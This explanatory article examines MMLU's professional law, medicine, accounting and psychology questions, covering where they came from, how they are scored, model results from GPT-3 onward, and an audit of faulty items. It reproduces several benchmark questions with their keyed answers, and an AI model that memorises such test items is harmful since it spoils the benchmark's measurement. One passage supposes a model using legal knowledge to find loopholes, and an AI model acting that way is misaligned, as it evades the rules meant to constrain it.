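# MMLU's professional law, medicine and accounting questions as early tests of AI against professional exams

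## How MMLU turned licensing-exam practice questions into a test

Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU, is a multiple-choice test for language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. It has about 15,900 questions with four options each, in 57 subjects that range from elementary mathematics to world religions. Four of the subjects are labeled "professional": law, medicine, accounting and psychology. Many of their questions are practice questions for the exams Americans must pass to enter those professions, or close imitations of them. Until researchers began giving models whole licensing exams in 2023, a model's accuracy on these subjects was a common stand-in for professional competence.

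Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built the test, which they introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), because models had been beating human scores on existing tests within a year or so. The best models took about a year to beat the human score on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, and about as long on SuperGLUE, its harder 2019 successor. Models were making similarly fast progress on tests of everyday common sense, which covered, in the researchers' words, "abilities that almost every child has". Meanwhile, developers were training models on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, which are full of specialist knowledge that hardly any test covered.

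MMLU came without a large training set. Researchers had usually trained a model on thousands of sample questions and then tested it on more of the same kind. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure what a model had already picked up in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. They gave the example of law, where the legal encyclopedia *Corpus Juris Secundum* runs to 164 volumes but fewer than 5,000 multistate bar exam questions were available. They thought it implausible that anyone could learn all of the law from a small number of practice tests. They chose multiple choice because free text is hard to grade and has no standard measure.

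### Where the questions came from

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources: practice material for exams, undergraduate course questions, and questions written for readers of Oxford University Press books. The original paper gives little detail on which question came from where. The best account of the sources is in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), for which Gema, Leang and colleagues rechecked 100 questions from every subject and looked for the original page of each.

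The medicine questions are the easiest to trace. They come from the public sample questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). One, about a 63-year-old man with a clot in his leg and a tumour in his pancreas, appears word for word as question 13 in USMLE's *Step 1 Sample Test Questions* (2021). The official version has five answer options, but MMLU includes only the first four, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in five to one in four.

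The accounting questions come mainly from Financial Accounting and Reporting, one section of the CPA exam for US accountants, but some cover auditing, regulation and valuation. The psychology subject includes questions in the style of the Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology (EPPP), which most US states and Canadian provinces use.

The source of the law questions is less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues link the subject to the multistate bar exam, the multiple-choice part of the bar exam in most US states, and the topics they list (torts, criminal law, contracts, property, evidence) are all tested on it. But neither they nor Gema and colleagues name the collection that the students drew on, so "bar-exam-style" is the safest description of the questions.

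Some other MMLU subjects sound similar to these four but come from quite different sources. Most of the jurisprudence questions come from a student textbook, Wacks's *Understanding Jurisprudence*, and most of the international law questions from another, by Bantekas and Papastavridis. Clinical knowledge draws on nursing and clinical skills manuals and on a book about the biochemistry of sports performance. One of its questions is how many times to try to insert a cannula before handing the patient over to a senior colleague. A high score on these subjects is evidence that a model has learned material from introductory textbooks, but it has no direct connection with a licensing exam. Pooling these subjects with the professional ones under "law" or "medicine" mixes two kinds of test.

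### Three questions worked through

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated the law questions with one about a hermit who has put up a sign warning off salesmen and trespassers. An encyclopedia salesman ignores the sign and drives up to the house, and an explosive charge under the driveway injures him. The test-taker must decide whether he can recover damages. Two options are "yes" and two are "no", each with a reason or condition attached. The keyed answer is that he can, if the hermit was responsible for the charge.

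The answer key is right under general US tort law. An occupier may not use deadly force merely to keep people off land, and may not use a hidden device to do what he could not lawfully do in person. In the best-known case, *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a trespasser shot by a spring gun in an empty farmhouse. A candidate who knows that rule still has to reject three tempting answers. The salesman did ignore the sign, but a warning to proceed at one's own risk does not entitle an occupier to use explosives against visitors. Hermit may have feared for his family, but self-defence requires a present threat, and a buried charge can injure someone who poses none. The other "yes" answer would excuse Hermit if he had meant only to deter intruders, but the law has no such exception for explosives.

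Law students also get such facts in essay questions. In an exam question on the website of the University of Denver (2020), a blast wounds a police officer who has put his head round the open door of a market, and the student has to discuss the defendant's possible defences. A grader can tell from the essay whether the student knows the reason for the result, but not from an MMLU answer, which is only one letter.

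In the medical question, a surgeon removes a man's thyroid because of cancer and ties off several bleeding vessels on the left side of the neck. Afterwards the man's blood calcium is low, and the candidate must pick the vessel whose damage explains this. The answer marked correct is a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, an artery at the base of the neck.

Answering the question takes several steps. The patient's calcium is 7.5 mg/dL, below the normal range of 8.4 to 10.2 in the USMLE table. Albumin, the blood protein that carries much of the calcium, is normal, so the low reading is genuine. Low calcium after thyroid surgery suggests a problem with the parathyroids, small glands behind the thyroid that keep calcium up. When surgery causes these glands to fail, it is usually by accidental injury to them or their blood supply, according to the medical reference work AMBOSS. Their main supply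 is the inferior thyroid artery, which branches off the thyrocervical trunk.

The patient's parathyroid hormone level does not fit this explanation. It is 200 pg/mL, well above the USMLE range of 10 to 60, but damaged glands should produce too little hormone. Working glands would produce a high level when calcium is low, because low calcium triggers the hormone's release, as the clinical review *Parathyroid Disorders* explains. Perhaps the question dates from an older laboratory method with a higher normal range. The keyed answer is still the best of the four, but an attentive doctor would question the hormone level. A model that merely associates thyroid surgery and low calcium with the correct artery would answer correctly without noticing the discrepancy.

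In the accounting question, Krete earns only wages, and her employer has withheld $16,000 in federal income tax over the year. In April she applies for more time to file and pays another $300. Two weeks later she files, with a total tax of $16,500, and pays the rest. How much is subject to the penalty for underpaying estimated tax?

Krete owes no penalty. US taxpayers generally have to pay income tax as they earn the income, through withholding or estimated payments, and the IRS may charge a penalty if they fall short. But paying 90% of the year's tax on time is enough to avoid it, and 90% of Krete's $16,500 tax is $14,850, less than the $16,000 her employer withheld. The same question, lightly reworded, appears with the same calculation and answer in UNC Charlotte's *Tax Penalties* (2015), a set of course materials for accounting students, so it was in circulation at least five years before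 MMLU. Krete would also avoid the penalty under a second rule in those materials, which exempts people who owe less than $1,000 beyond their withholding, because she owed only $500.

Answering this question requires knowing one threshold and doing one multiplication. The irrelevant details make it difficult. The extension and the late balance matter for other penalties, not this one, and the wrong options are figures that a confused candidate might produce: $500 is the shortfall in withholding, $1,650 is a tenth of the tax, and $16,500 is all of it.

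### How a model's answer becomes a score

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, with a fixed prompt format. The prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions, with answers, about the subject. Five solved questions follow, each with its options and the correct letter. The same five are used throughout a subject. The prompt ends with the question to be answered, its four options, and the word "Answer:". Showing a model a few solved examples in this way, without changing the model itself, is called few-shot prompting.

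A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The researchers compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and take the most probable as the model's answer. If it matches the key, the model gets the point. Suppose that on Krete's tax question a model gives 0.31 to A, 0.29 to B, 0.22 to C and 0.18 to D. Its answer is A, which is correct, and it gets the same point as a model that gave A 0.97. A model cannot leave a question blank, and blind guessing scores 25% on average (the chance level).

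The model must also give its letter straight after "Answer:", so it has to get from $16,500 to $14,850 without writing down any working, whereas a human candidate would have scratch paper. Practice has since changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *MMLU*, a guide to running the test, defaults to a prompt with no solved examples and recommends it for instruction-tuned models, which are further trained on tasks phrased as instructions and so answer requests directly. Scores from different years may therefore come from different prompts.

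### Subject sizes and what they do to the averages

The released test set has 14,042 questions, spread very unevenly across subjects. The sizes below are from Gema and colleagues, and the shares and margins are calculated from them.

| Subject | Type of question | Test questions | Share of all questions | 95% margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | Bar-exam-style | 1,534 | 10.9% | ±2.5 points |
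| Professional psychology | EPPP-style | 612 | 4.4% | ±4.0 points |
| Professional accounting | Mainly CPA financial reporting | 282 | 2.0% | ±5.8 points |
| Professional medicine | USMLE samples | 272 | 1.9% | ±5.9 points |

Law is the largest subject in the test, and its weight in the overall score depends on the averaging method. If every question counts equally, law makes up about 11% of the score. If the score is the average of the 57 subject accuracies, law counts for 1/57, or less than 2%. A model with 50% on law and 70% on every other subject would score 67.8% overall by the first method and 69.6% by the second, a gap that can change the order of a ranking.

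The margins in the table come from the standard formula for a proportion, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. They show how far a score might move on a new set of similar questions of the same size. A gap between 50% and 55% on medicine is 14 questions, which could easily be luck. At 90% accuracy the margin for medicine narrows to about 3.6 points. Hendrycks and colleagues rightly point out that even their smallest subjects, at 100 questions, are longer than most exams for people. But most such exams only have to separate a pass from a fail, while readers of MMLU results often compare models a few points apart. The formula also assumes a random draw, and the students collected questions that were free online, so the real uncertainty is larger.

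### The human scores

Hendrycks and colleagues gave three figures for human accuracy. Workers without special training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored 34.5% on the test, less than ten percentage points above chance. For medicine, the researchers cited an accuracy of about 87% for a USMLE candidate at the 95th percentile. They estimated expert-level accuracy on the whole test at 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile accuracy for each underlying exam where they could find it and making "an educated guess" where they could not.

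The 89.8% estimate of expert accuracy on MMLU, which later claims about models reaching expert level relied on, did not come from a panel of experts taking the test. One of its inputs, 87%, is what an outstanding candidate scores on the real USMLE, rather than what a typical doctor would score on MMLU's 272 professional medicine questions. A model could therefore fall well short of 89.8% and still do better than many people who go on to practise. Because the estimate involved guesswork, "around 90%" would have been fairer than a figure with a decimal place. The researchers published no separate human figures for law or accounting, so a model's score on either can only be compared with this general estimate.

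## GPT-3's results in 2020 and the attempt to train a better law model

GPT-3 scored far below the 89.8% estimated for experts. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the four versions that OpenAI then offered, which were, from smallest to largest, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. With five solved examples in the prompt, the three smaller versions scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would produce. Davinci, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), scored 43.9% with the examples and 37.7% without them.

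The researchers read this as a sudden jump, because models of up to 13 billion parameters showed no measurable knowledge on the test and the largest model, Davinci, did. But OpenAI had not confirmed the sizes of the smaller versions. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which introduced an openly released language model, puts them at about 0.35, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, rather than the 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion that Hendrycks and colleagues gave. If the lower figures are right, Davinci was 26 times the size of the next largest version, and accuracy may have risen gradually across sizes that nobody had tested.

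UnifiedQA, with 11 billion parameters, did better than GPT-3, though it had only a sixteenth as many parameters as GPT-3's Davinci version. Its developers had fine-tuned T5, a Google model, on existing sets of questions, including reading comprehension exams. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it without further training, and it scored 48.9%. A 3-billion-parameter version scored 43.7%, almost level with GPT-3, and the smallest, with 60 million, scored 29.3%. Some of this advantage may come from practice at exam questions rather than knowledge of the subjects. The researchers also credited T5's large pretraining dataset, because GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, reached only 32.4% after fine-tuning on similar questions. UnifiedQA was more sensitive to format than GPT-3, and its accuracy fell by several points when the researchers left out a marker at the end of the input.

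### Scores in the four professional subjects

GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Hendrycks and colleagues plotted its scores on the professional subjects without printing the numbers, but later papers give three sets of them. An appendix to *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first model of that name, gives a full list for the usual five-example test. *GPT-NeoX-20B* gives results for prompts with no examples. The supplement to *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports results on MMLU's validation set, a separate, much smaller set of questions, both with the usual prompt and with one that makes the model write out its reasoning first.

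| Subject | Test set, five examples | Test set, no examples | Validation set, five examples | Validation set, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional accounting | 33.0% | 28.7% | 29.0% | 35.5% |
| Professional law | 34.5% | 26.1% | 31.2% | 26.5% |
| Professional medicine | 36.0% | 32.4% | 32.3% | 38.7% |
| Professional psychology | 44.5% | 33.5% | 37.7% | 43.5% |

Accounting, not law, had the lowest score of the four in the standard test, by 1.5 points, but with only 282 accounting questions that order could easily be luck. The *LLaMA* figures also look like readings from the original plot, since they all fall on whole or half points and the one for college medicine is 48.0%, where Hendrycks and colleagues printed 47.4%. Of the 57 subjects in that list, 13 had lower scores than law, most of them mathematical.

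The original paper's abstract describes accuracy on law as "near-random", which does not fit GPT-3's score of 34.5%. Random guessing on 1,534 questions would get about 384 right, give or take 33. GPT-3 got about 529, which is better than guessing but far too low to be useful. The description does fit GPT-3's score without examples, 26.1%, which is within about one standard error of chance. In that version of the test, law did score lowest of the four.

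Adding five solved questions to the prompt apparently raised the law score by more than eight points. Some of the difference may come from the testing software, because two different teams produced the scores. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) warns that scores can depend heavily on the wording of the instructions and the choice of examples. It cites a Gemini model for which Google reported 71.8% and outside testers got 65.2%, both using five examples. A gap of a few points between two published GPT-3 scores is therefore weak evidence about GPT-3 itself.

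### Training a small model on case law

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to build a better law model. They collected about 2,000 more law questions and used them to fine-tune RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with 125 million parameters. It scored 32.8% on MMLU's law questions. In a second attempt, they continued RoBERTa's pretraining on about 1.6 million legal case summaries from the Harvard Law Library's collection before fine-tuning it, and it scored 36.1%. They called the success limited and concluded that more pretraining on relevant, high-quality text can help but may not substantially improve the models of the time.

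The case summaries added 3.3 points, or about 51 questions. Chance could just explain a gap that size if the two versions had taken different tests of this length. They answered the same questions, which makes a real improvement more likely, but there is only one score for each. The effect of the 2,000 practice questions is harder to estimate because the paper gives no law score for RoBERTa without them. Its accuracy on MMLU as a whole, after more general fine-tuning, was 27.9%, so a gain of around five points is a reasonable guess.

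The result looks much less like a failure when compared with GPT-3's. RoBERTa scored 36.1% on law, slightly above GPT-3's 34.5%, although GPT-3 has 1,400 times as many parameters. The comparison was uneven, since RoBERTa had trained on thousands of law questions and GPT-3 had been given five, and the difference in scores is too small to show that RoBERTa was better. Still, on this one subject, a modest amount of specialised training helped a small model about as much as an enormous increase in size helped a general one.

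The experiment does not show how much a large model would have gained from the same material, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not repeat the law training on anything larger than RoBERTa-base. With 125 million parameters, that model has little room to store what it reads and limited ability to apply it. The UnifiedQA results suggest how much size matters here. With the same kind of fine-tuning, the 60-million-parameter version scored four points above chance and the 11-billion-parameter version scored 24 points above. The law result is therefore weak evidence against specialised training in general.

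The choice of training text may have mattered too. A case summary reports one court's decision in one dispute, often under one state's law, while bar-exam-style questions require applying a general rule to invented facts, as with the hermit's buried explosives. A treatise or a set of worked answers would have been closer to the task, but the researchers did not report trying either.

### The researchers' explanations

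"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" gave one explanation, that GPT-3 picks up facts more readily than procedures. For example, GPT-3 correctly completed a sentence listing the order of operations in arithmetic (parentheses, exponents, multiplication and so on), but gave 3 as the answer to (1 + 1) × 2. It also scored higher on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%), although people learn elementary mathematics first.

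GPT-3's scores on the professional subjects partly support this. It scored 55.0% on jurisprudence and 55.5% on international law, where most questions come from student textbooks, but 34.5% on professional law, where the candidate must apply a rule to a set of facts. The gap in medicine was smaller, with 48.0% on clinical knowledge and 36.0% on the licensing questions. GPT-3 also scored low on accounting, which often requires a calculation. However, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of procedure, because the professional questions also require more advanced knowledge. Question length alone probably does not explain the gaps, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that among questions longer than 280 characters, GPT-3 gave slightly more probability to the right answer as length increased.

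If GPT-3 knew the rules and only lacked room to apply them, writing out its reasoning should have helped. The last column of the table gives a rough test. Accounting and medicine scores each rose by about six points, but that is only two more correct answers on each 31-question validation set. The law score, based on 170 questions, fell by nearly five points. Either GPT-3 knew too little law for the extra steps to help, or it was too weak at reasoning to use them. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) gives better evidence for this distinction between knowledge and reasoning. Gopher, a DeepMind model larger than GPT-3, improved greatly on fact-heavy subjects such as medicine but not on abstract algebra or high school mathematics.

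A second explanation was that practice questions were scarce. The researchers had already put more than 1,500 law questions into the test and gathered another 2,000 for RoBERTa. If most of these were multistate bar questions, they had used over two thirds of the available supply of at most 5,000, and another round of practice questions could not have been much bigger. Future models would therefore have to learn the law from ordinary legal text during pretraining. This seems right, but such text is plentiful, as the 1.6 million case summaries show, so the scarcity of practice questions better explains why practice tests were not the way forward than why GPT-3 knew so little law despite its extensive pretraining.

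The researchers also doubted that larger models alone would solve the test. They relied on an earlier finding that a tenfold increase in model size needs about five times as much training text. A model ten times the size of GPT-3 would be extremely expensive, and text on obscure subjects might run out because people write far less about them than about everyday life. In their own tests, increasing GPT-3's size had raised its score from chance to 43.9%, but UnifiedQA had scored higher at a fraction of the size.

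Later models continued to improve despite worries that progress would stall, and their results supported the view that parameter count was the wrong thing to watch. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported an MMLU score of 67.6% for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as GPT-3. By the end of 2022, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3, GPT-3.5, had reached the average passing rate on multiple-choice bar exam questions in torts and evidence, according to *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), although it trailed human candidates by about 17 points overall.

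### Why weakness in law seemed to matter for alignment

Hendrycks and colleagues found the low law score more worrying than low scores in subjects such as chemistry. They grouped it with GPT-3's 26.0% on moral scenarios, a subject that asks for judgments about everyday conduct in short stories, and took the two results as evidence that models were "notably poor at modeling human (dis)approval". They argued that high performance on both subjects was crucial for aligning future systems with human values. In their view, a system that acts in the world also has to understand rules and regulations to be constrained by them.

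The practical point is stronger. A system cannot reliably obey a rule that it cannot apply to a particular case, and bar-exam-style questions test that skill. But understanding a rule does not guarantee obeying it. Because the test is entirely multiple choice, a model could score 100% on professional law and still use its knowledge to find loopholes.

The law questions are a much less convincing measure of human approval, because many rules of property, contract and evidence are technical and most people have no feelings about them. The moral scenarios score is hard to interpret because each question asks about two stories, and the model gets the point only if it judges both correctly. A model that was right about 60% of single stories would get about 36% of the questions right, assuming its mistakes were independent. GPT-3 also scored 44.5% on moral disputes, which covers arguments about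 topics such as the death penalty. It was bad at morality in one format and mediocre in another, which is weaker evidence for the alignment argument than the pairing with law suggests.

### Confidence and memorised questions

Professionals need to know when they are unsure so that they can look something up or ask a colleague. Hendrycks and colleagues checked GPT-3's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matched its accuracy. For each subject, they compared the average probability the model gave its chosen answers with the share it got right. A perfectly calibrated model with an average confidence of 60% would be right 60% of the time.

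Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3's confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, depending on the subject. With examples, the largest gap was 14 points. The correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects also rose from 0.63 to 0.81, which made confidence a fair guide to the subjects GPT-3 was good at, though a guide to which answers were wrong would be more useful. When asked how many chromosomes all human somatic cells contain, it answered 23 with 97.5% confidence, but 23 is the number of pairs. Many of its other confident mistakes were also correct answers to slightly different questions. Such mistakes are a problem on the bar exam because the wrong options in a law question are often what the answer would be if one fact were changed.

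The researchers also checked for contamination, meaning test questions in the model's training text. Memorised passages are highly predictable to a model, so if memorisation were inflating the scores, accuracy should have been highest in the subjects whose questions were most predictable to GPT-3. Instead, accuracy tended to be lower in those subjects, with a correlation of −0.43 without examples and −0.56 with them. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had not memorised their exact questions. They added that most of the questions came from PDFs or websites that put questions and answers on separate pages.

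This check could detect only widespread memorisation. It compared averages for whole subjects, so a few dozen memorised questions among the 1,534 in law would hardly have changed the result. Subjects also differ in difficulty and in how predictable their wording is, and either difference could hide an effect of memorisation. The check also looked for exact wording, so it could miss practice questions that circulate in reworded forms, as Krete's tax problem did.

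GPT-3's low scores are better reassurance against memorisation than the correlations are. If it had memorised the answers to some law questions and guessed at all the others, it would have needed to memorise about 13% of them to reach 34.5%, and any real legal knowledge would lower that share. Later models with high scores lack this reassurance, and their developers collected training text after the questions and answers had gone online together as a dataset.

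## How scores rose after 2021, and how far errors in the questions matter

Accuracy on professional law rose from GPT-3's 34.5% in 2020 to 56.5% in March 2022 and about 75% in mid-2024. The best models passed 90% on MMLU as a whole. Much of the early rise came from two DeepMind models, Gopher in December 2021 and Chinchilla in March 2022. The Chinchilla paper lists both models' scores for every subject. The table adds each gain in right answers and its margin of error.

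| Subject | Gopher (December 2021) | Chinchilla (March 2022) | Gain in points | Extra right answers | 95% margin on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 44.5% | 56.5% | 12.0 | about 184 | ±3.5 |
| Professional medicine | 64.0% | 75.4% | 11.4 | 31 | ±7.7 |
| Professional accounting | 44.3% | 52.1% | 7.8 | 22 | ±8.2 |
| Professional psychology | 68.1% | 75.7% | 7.6 | 46 | ±5.0 |
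| All 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% | 7.6 | | |

The margins are calculated as if the two runs were independent samples. On that basis, the law gain is far too large to be luck, while the accounting gain is just within the margin. But both models answered the same questions, so the formula overstates the uncertainty. A net gain of 22 accounting questions would be unlikely to be luck if there were fewer than about 126 questions, out of 282, that one model got right and the other got wrong. Unrelated models with these scores would differ in this way on about 142. Two models trained on the same collection of text should differ on fewer, so the accounting gain is probably real too.

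This progress was faster than forecasters had expected. Jacob Steinhardt, one of MMLU's creators, had collected 73 competitive forecasters' predictions of the best overall score. The predictions averaged 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Gopher passed the first figure six months early, and Chinchilla passed the second by more than four points, 15 months early. The forecasts covered only the overall average, and Chinchilla's law score was still below both figures.

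### Why Chinchilla beat a larger model

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters, but DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, over four times as many as Gopher. The text came from the same collection in slightly different proportions, and the two models took about the same amount of computing to train. The models also had minor technical differences, but the comparison is close to a controlled test of whether to use computing for a bigger model or for more text.

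DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of many smaller training runs. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text. By this formula, cutting Gopher's size to Chinchilla's raises the loss by about 0.03, but training on Chinchilla's extra text lowers it by about 0.09, so Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

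The extra training text seems to have helped especially with law. DeepMind measured how well Gopher and Chinchilla predicted various kinds of text. Chinchilla needed 7% fewer bits than Gopher to encode a collection of US court opinions, compared with 3% to 4% fewer for medical abstracts and general web pages. This fits with law having the largest gain of the four professional subjects, though one pair of models is weak evidence for a link.

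Chinchilla, which was trained on more text than Gopher, did better on 51 subjects but worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. A wide gap also remained between textbook law and applied law, as Chinchilla scored 90.9% on international law but 56.5% on professional law. In medicine the equivalent gap had closed, with scores of 75.1% on clinical knowledge and 75.4% on the licensing questions.

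### Instruction tuning, answer formats and written reasoning

Later gains came partly from what models learned after pretraining, including how to take a multiple-choice test. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) showed that GPT-3 had trouble connecting letters with answers. They asked it what greenhouses are great for, with pizza as option A and French beans as option C. It chose A, and it still chose A when they swapped the two foods.

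They then compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, on 500 elementary science questions. In one method, the model rated the text of each answer separately, without letters. With the best version of this method, GPT-3 scored 57.4% and InstructGPT 58.4%. When the models were given all the options together and had to choose a letter, as in MMLU, GPT-3 scored 41.4% and InstructGPT 77.4%.

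GPT-3 may have missed some of MMLU's law and medicine questions because it handled the multiple-choice format poorly. Part of the later rise in scores may have come from better handling of the format rather than from more professional knowledge. Results on elementary science questions don't show how large either effect was, because those questions are much shorter and easier than bar-exam-style ones.

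The same researchers tested Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, on MMLU. With five examples in the prompt, it scored 69.5%, slightly above Chinchilla. Without examples, it scored 62.1% when it chose among letters and 49.5% when it rated each answer separately, so the choice of method alone changed the score by more than 12 points.

Some of the subject scores published at the time for GPT-3.5 and for Flan-PaLM, Google's instruction-tuned model of 2022, appear to come from the small validation set, so they are not directly comparable with scores from the full test. The validation set has only 31 accounting questions. A score of 41.9% is 13 right answers, and one more would make it 45.2%.

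Scores for GPT-4 and its competitors also depend on who runs the test and how. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4, but Stanford CRFM got 82.4% with a standard prompt that asked for only the letter of the answer. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the usual five examples and 90.04% with a method that has the model write out its reasoning many times and takes the majority answer if enough attempts agree. Only the higher Gemini score exceeds the 89.8% estimated for human experts.

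OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It learned to break problems into steps and correct its mistakes through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs. It scored higher than GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model, on 54 of MMLU's 57 subjects. The overall gain was modest, from 88.0% to 90.8%, because there was little room left for improvement. An early version, o1-preview, scored higher than o1, at 92.3%.

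Most recently, *Reinforcement Inference* (Sun, 2026) reported that DeepSeek-v3.2, an open model from late 2025, scored 91.1% with no examples in the prompt. The law scores in the next table come from Gema and colleagues, who used results from Stanford's leaderboard.

| Model | Date | Law | All 57 subjects | How tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | October 2022 | – | 69.5% | Five examples |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 version | 73% | 82.4% | Five examples, letter only |
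| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 72% | 84.6% | Five examples, letter only |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 72% | 88.0% | Law: five examples, letter only. Overall: OpenAI's own test |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 75% | – | Five examples, letter only |
| o1 | September 2024 | – | 90.8% | OpenAI's own test, with long reasoning |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Late 2025 | – | 91.1% | No examples |

A model can score high overall but much lower on law. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 91.1% overall, getting about 1,245 of the 14,042 questions wrong. It could have reached that score with only 75% on law by getting 93% of the other questions right.

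### What the audit found in the questions

By mid-2024, law scores seemed to have stalled, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet only two points ahead of a version of GPT-4 from a year earlier. This may be because many of the remaining "errors" were faults in the test. To measure such faults, Gema and colleagues rechecked 100 questions per subject and called the result MMLU-Redux.

For each question, the annotators checked whether the wording and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key listed that option. When they could not find a question's original source, they consulted textbooks or official websites. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have a fault. Law was the fourth worst subject, with faults in 18 in 100 questions.

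| Subject | Faulty questions in 100 | Unclear question or options | No correct answer | Several correct answers | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 18 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Professional accounting | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Professional psychology | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Professional medicine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one faulty medical question was missing its photograph. A psychology question had no correct answer because 0.12 appeared as 0.42. Neither kind of fault is common enough to affect the scores much.

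The faults in the accounting questions are less serious than they look. In the example that Gema and colleagues give, the calculation comes to $241,843 and the answer marked correct is $242,000. No option is exactly right, but a candidate who did the calculation would choose the nearest figure and get the point. Gema and colleagues considered the accounting questions high quality.

Law is harder to judge because two lawyers can reasonably disagree about the answer. The questions also assume US law, usually without saying so. This is sometimes obvious, as in a question in the appendix to Robinson and colleagues' paper about the best constitutional challenge to a state's ban on disposing of nuclear waste, where the options include the commerce clause and the Fourteenth Amendment. But a question about a contract or a self-defence claim may contain no such clue, and the answer could differ in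 England or even between US states. Accounting has the same problem, and in both subjects an answer that was correct when the question was written can become wrong if the rules change.

The figure of 18 is uncertain. With 100 questions checked, the share of faulty questions in the whole law subject could easily be seven points higher or lower. Gema and colleagues measured how well three annotators agreed on five subjects, but not on law. Another group of lawyers might accept some of the 11 questions with several correct answers, or reject other questions. When the researchers asked four language models to find the faults, the best one on law found 6 of the 18 without reference material.

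### Do faulty questions explain the plateau in law?

A rough calculation suggests that faulty questions explain only a small part of the models' shortfall in law. An ideal lawyer would correctly answer the 82 sound questions of the 100. On the 11 with several correct answers, the lawyer would pick the one in the answer key half the time, assuming two correct answers each. The lawyer would guess on the five unclear questions and lose the point on the two with a wrong answer key, for an expected score of about 89%. Even a lawyer who lost the point on every faulty question would score 82%, well above the best models of mid-2024.

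The models' scores also suggest that faulty questions did not hold down law results as they did in virology. When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty law questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 75% to 77%, GPT-4's fell from 73% to 68%, and the average across the ten models they compared fell from 69.3% to 68.9%. In virology, where 57 of 100 questions had faults, removing them raised most models' scores from around 60% to around 90%.

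With only 82 questions left, each score has a margin of error of about nine or ten points, so the individual changes mean little. The "before" and "after" scores for law may also come from different sets of answers, as the scores for college chemistry seem to. College chemistry has exactly 100 questions, so the audit covered all of them, and it found 75 sound. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.53 on the whole subject and 0.76 on the sound questions, which would mean 53 right answers in total but 57 on the sound questions alone. That is impossible if both scores come from the same set of answers.

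Even the best of the ten models missed about 19 of 82 law questions in which the auditors had found no errors. These models had to answer with a letter straight away, without written reasoning, so the plateau doesn't show how well a model like o1 could do on the same questions.

### Had the models memorised the answers?

Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic, models matched the answer key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. Reasoning should not lead a model to a faulty key, so they suggested that the models might have seen these questions and answers in training.

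At least part of this has a simpler explanation. If a question has two defensible answers and the key lists one of them, a model that knows the law can still match the key. This type of fault makes up 11 of the 18 faults in law and 9 of the 13 in formal logic, the two exceptions. It makes up only 7 of 134 in the other five subjects compared, where accuracy generally fell on faulty questions.

A model that chose at random between two defensible answers, and guessed on the unclear questions, would match the answer key on only about 7 of the 18 law questions, or 37%, well below the models' accuracy on sound questions. The explanation therefore works only if the keyed answer is usually the better of the two, which is plausible because whoever wrote the question presumably chose it for a reason.

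Comparing law scores between columns is unreliable, so the difference between a model's two scores is weak evidence of whether it memorised the answers. Taken at face value, the difference would mean that GPT-4 matched 17 of the 18 faulty keys, which would be strong evidence of memorisation. For Qwen2, a Chinese open model with similar overall accuracy on law, the figure is only 5.

Questions with a wrong answer key are a better test of memorisation, because a model that knows the subject should match the wrong key only if it has memorised it. The law sample has only two such questions. Virology has 33, and accuracy there was much lower on faulty questions than on sound ones. The models had evidently not memorised the virology keys wholesale, although these are in the same public dataset as the law keys.

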